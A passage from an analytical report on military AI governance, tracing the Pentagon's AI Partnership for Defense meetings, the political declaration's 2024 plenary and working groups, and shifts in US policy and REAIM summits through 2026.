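| 8 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 9 | 10–11 April 2024 | Pentagon AI office | Acquisition and partnerships |
| 10 | 28 October 2024 | Pentagon AI office | Putting responsible AI into practice |
| 11 | 25 June 2025 | Pentagon AI office | AI use cases |

The eighth meeting may have been about command and control. The Pentagon AI office did not list that subject among the forum's topics in June 2023, but did when it announced the ninth meeting (CDAO, 2024).

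After the first meeting, the discussions turned practical. At the second, delegates still discussed responsible use but concentrated on data, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s AI Center Steers International Forum to Advance Military Tech Cooperation* (2021). They worked through scenarios about the data problems armed forces face, from the back office to the front line. The third meeting covered recruiting, training and keeping staff.

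Britain ran the fourth meeting. In JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center participates in the fourth International AI Dialogue*, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, the centre's director, said that no single form of governance suits every country, but that hearing how others went about it was "exceedingly fruitful". Canada hosted the fifth, where delegates discussed how to use and protect commercial technology, according to JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Holds fifth International Dialogue for AI in Defense* (2022). By June 2023 the agenda had become quite technical, with sessions on labelling data and measuring its quality.

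A defence ministry could use much of this to carry out the declaration. Training is one of the declaration's ten measures, and better data can help reduce unintended bias. But the partnership took up both subjects in 2021, about two years before the declaration, and a ministry adopting AI would need training and better data anyway.

In 2020 the JAIC set a goal of developing shared frameworks and tools, but none of the later accounts mentions a finished version. The group may have produced something in private, since confidentiality is part of its appeal, but the published accounts describe only talks.

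### The March 2024 plenary

The endorsing states held their first plenary meeting near Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. Pentagon and State Department officials planned it together. More than 150 representatives of 60 countries attended, according to Breaking Defense. Forty-six of the countries, including the United States, had endorsed the declaration, and the other 14 were observers. Eight other endorsing states apparently did not attend.

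The State Department's Mallory Stewart opened the meeting, and Madeline Mortelmans, then acting assistant secretary of defense for strategy, closed it. Mortelmans told Breaking Defense that both departments wanted the declaration to be more than "a piece of paper". The agenda drew heavily on the Pentagon's methods, though both officials insisted that the United States had things to learn too. Mortelmans gave Ukraine's wartime experience with AI and autonomy as an example.

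The delegates set up three working groups to study how to implement the measures. The groups were to work for a year and then report to a second plenary. The letters in the table show which part of the declaration's text each of Breaking Defense's descriptions corresponds to.

| Working group | Leaders | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | H, I and J: well-defined uses, testing, safeguards |
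| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | E, F and G: appropriate care, transparency, training |
| Oversight | Austria | B, C and D: legal review, senior oversight, unintended bias |

Measure A, the general instruction to adopt the other measures, was the only one without a group. The United States took on the most technical of the measures, where Mortelmans thought it had a "comparative advantage".

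Stewart argued that defining what a system is for sounds like the simplest of these, but is easy to get wrong. In a civilian example Stewart gave, courts had fined lawyers because briefs they wrote with ChatGPT cited cases that did not exist. An army that used a system for the wrong task could do far more damage.

The groups are not known to have published any results, and there is no sign that the second plenary took place.

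### Where the two initiatives met

The clearest practical link is the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the Pentagon AI office released online in 2023. It is meant to help officials turn ethical principles into checks on projects. Matthew Kuan Johnson, its chief architect, explained it to the plenary and answered questions. He said afterwards that allied delegates were very positive, especially about the Pentagon's decision to share so much of the material openly.

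Johnson wanted such tools to produce evidence, and said a military should have processes, tests and metrics with which it can "demonstrate how you are following the principles". The declaration asks for rigorous testing but does not explain how to do it, so the toolkit could fill that gap. At a Pentagon forum that October, Kathleen Hicks said allies were among the outside users of the department's guidelines and toolkits, the Pentagon's news service reported. In December 2024 the office added a version for generative AI, according to CDAO's news page.

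The office that ran the partnership also helped other governments apply the declaration, but this work did not depend on the partnership. Any state that endorsed the declaration could use the toolkit, whether or not it belonged to the smaller forum.

The partnership held its ninth meeting three weeks after the plenary, which was an obvious time to start if officials had wanted it to take on part of the declaration's work. The delegates discussed acquisition and partnerships instead, and CDAO did not mention the declaration or its new working groups in its account of the meeting.

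The partnership and the declaration were most closely linked in October 2024, at a three-day Pentagon forum on responsible AI in Reston, Virginia. The partnership's tenth meeting, its first in person, opened the forum, and Hicks announced the declaration's new total of endorsers there. CDAO's *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024) describes the meeting's panels and tabletop exercises on putting responsible AI into practice, held in a confidential setting meant to encourage frank talk. Radha Plumb, then head of CDAO, called the partnership a practical means of realising AI's promise "in a way that is consistent with our values".

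This is good evidence that officials saw the partnership and the declaration as part of the same broad effort, but it does not show that they had connected the two. The published account of the partnership's meeting, including its quote from Plumb, does not mention the declaration.

The declaration had its own working groups to work out how to apply its measures, so it seems unlikely that the declaration set the norms and left the partnership to work out how to apply them. Of the five countries that led the groups, only the United States and Canada were in the partnership. Bahrain, which co-led the most technical group, was not a member.

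The two groups' roles also differed loosely. Sixteen close partners could discuss their failures more freely than 60 governments could, while the larger meeting could reach countries that had barely started with military AI. But nobody is known to have planned this division, and shared staff and themes are enough to explain the contacts between the groups.

### The declaration after January 2025

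Other evidence supports Just Security's report that the declaration's process stopped in 2025. In a February 2026 article, *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn referred to the capacity-building work "previously done" under the declaration. Michael Horowitz had worked on the declaration at the Pentagon, so he would probably have known if the meetings had continued.

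The United States is not known to have formally withdrawn from the declaration. It would have little reason to, since a government can stop acting on a non-binding text without announcing it. The declaration has kept some standing. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) notes that the UN secretary-general's June 2025 report on military AI still listed it among state-led initiatives.

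There is little evidence that the other endorsers carried on without the United States. Israel had told the UN that it looked forward to future meetings. An undated notice on UN Web TV advertises a side event about how endorsing states were "working collaboratively" to apply the principles, but the event could easily have happened before the process stopped. None of the other four countries that led working groups is known to have called a meeting since.

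American diplomats have meanwhile taken a harder line at the UN. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), dated 27 October, rejects attempts by international bodies to control AI and claims the "global gold standard" for responsible military use. The United States also voted in a General Assembly committee against a resolution on military AI, though it had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, dates the vote to 6 November and gives the result as 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Just Security places the vote in October.

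The resolution was modest, and its main practical step was to arrange three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The American delegation still warned that the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology and American forces. When the full General Assembly adopted it on 1 December, the United States was again in the minority, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

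In the United States' *Explanation of vote*, the delegation welcomed engagement with other countries "outside the UN". It did not mention the declaration, although that was a natural example of such engagement, being American, voluntary and separate from the UN. The delegation also boasted that the American military had been the first to adopt ethical principles for AI. The diplomats had not disowned these principles, which the Pentagon adopted in 2020, during Donald Trump's first term, but they had apparently lost interest in spreading them.

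The vote also divided the partnership. At least 13 of its 16 countries sponsored the resolution, according to Bruun and colleagues' list, while the United States and Israel voted against it. Austria, Canada and Portugal, which had led working groups under the declaration, were also sponsors. These governments still wanted to discuss responsible military AI and had another forum for doing so.

The Pentagon's new AI strategy, dated 9 January 2026, took a similar approach. It is six pages long and centres on seven "Pace-Setting Projects", according to Breaking Defense. Just Security found that it mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle. The strategy calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and its limit on the use of AI is "any lawful use".

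That standard covers much less than the declaration. Of the ten measures, only the one on legal review is mainly about keeping AI use lawful. The others cover practices such as training, senior oversight and testing, which a government can neglect without necessarily breaking any law. The Pentagon may still follow these practices, but the strategy gives other governments little reason to think that Washington still wants to promote them.

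### From Seoul to A Coruña

The same change is visible at the REAIM summits. In September 2024 the United States endorsed the Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action, a set of 20 non-binding actions. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) counts 63 countries that adopted it. India and Israel attended but did not adopt it, and neither did China.

In February 2026 the United States sent a smaller delegation to the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, and did not endorse its outcome document, Pathways to Action. China did not endorse it either, making it the first REAIM document without the support of either country. Horowitz and Kahn counted 35 endorsements in the first days. By 26 February, 40 of the 85 attending states had endorsed it, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026).

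The low number probably had other causes besides American policy. Delegates told reporters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). But the two causes are hard to separate, because governments unsure how Washington will react have a reason to wait.

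Horowitz and Kahn suggested that REAIM could take on some of the declaration's practical work. They argued that militaries now want help using AI safely and effectively, while diplomats mostly discuss risks and restrictions. This is a sensible proposal, and REAIM has the advantage that middle powers started it and can run it without the United States. But it still lacks the institutions it would need for this work. An expert commission set up after the first summit recommended a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts, but RSIS found neither in Pathways to Action. There was also no agreement on whether to hold a fourth summit.

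### The partnership after January 2025

The partnership survived the change of administration, at least at first, and held its eleventh meeting on 25 June 2025, five months after the inauguration. Delegates heard about prototypes in practical use and about successes and difficulties with autonomy. Douglas Matty, then head of the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), told them that the question was no longer whether to adopt AI but how "quickly, responsibly, collaboratively, and strategically" to do so. CDAO still listed ethics among the forum's subjects.

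The office had reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense since 2022, but on 14 August 2025 the deputy secretary placed it under the department's research and engineering chief. CDAO (2025) presented the move as a way to speed up AI adoption. In the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), analysts called it "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the first director of the JAIC, thought it signaled to the armed forces that AI was not a priority. Supporters expected closer ties between research and use.

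The CDAO's new name, announced on 13 November 2026, followed a presidential order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that "defense partnerships" will continue uninterrupted. The phrase may cover the AI Partnership for Defense, but it could equally refer to work with companies.

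No twelfth meeting is publicly known. The first 11 took place about six months apart on average, and by early December 2026 more than 17 months had passed since the eleventh. If the partnership hasn't met since, this is the longest break in its history.

A private meeting is possible, and the office has become harder to follow. Most of what outsiders know about the partnership came from the office's old website. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that the redesigned site names only two officials and that a source described several senior posts as vacant.

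### Why the forum might have lasted longer

No official has publicly explained why the partnership met in 2025 while the declaration's process stopped, so any explanation is an inference. Most likely, the partnership's purpose suited the new administration. The White House wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, and a meeting where allies compare working systems helps it do so. The declaration was mainly meant to spread norms, which the administration had little interest in doing.

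The partnership was also easier to keep going than the declaration. One Pentagon office could invite 16 familiar institutions, usually to a video call, without asking any of them to take a public position. A second plenary would have needed a host, dozens of governments, and American diplomats willing to argue for the declaration.

The US objection at the UN that global bodies must not control American AI is a weaker explanation, because the United States wrote the declaration itself and the declaration leaves each government in charge of its own forces. The declaration's close association with the Biden administration may have mattered more, though there is no direct evidence of that either.

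All of this is based on a single meeting, which officials may have held only because the partnership usually met about twice a year and they had no instructions to stop.
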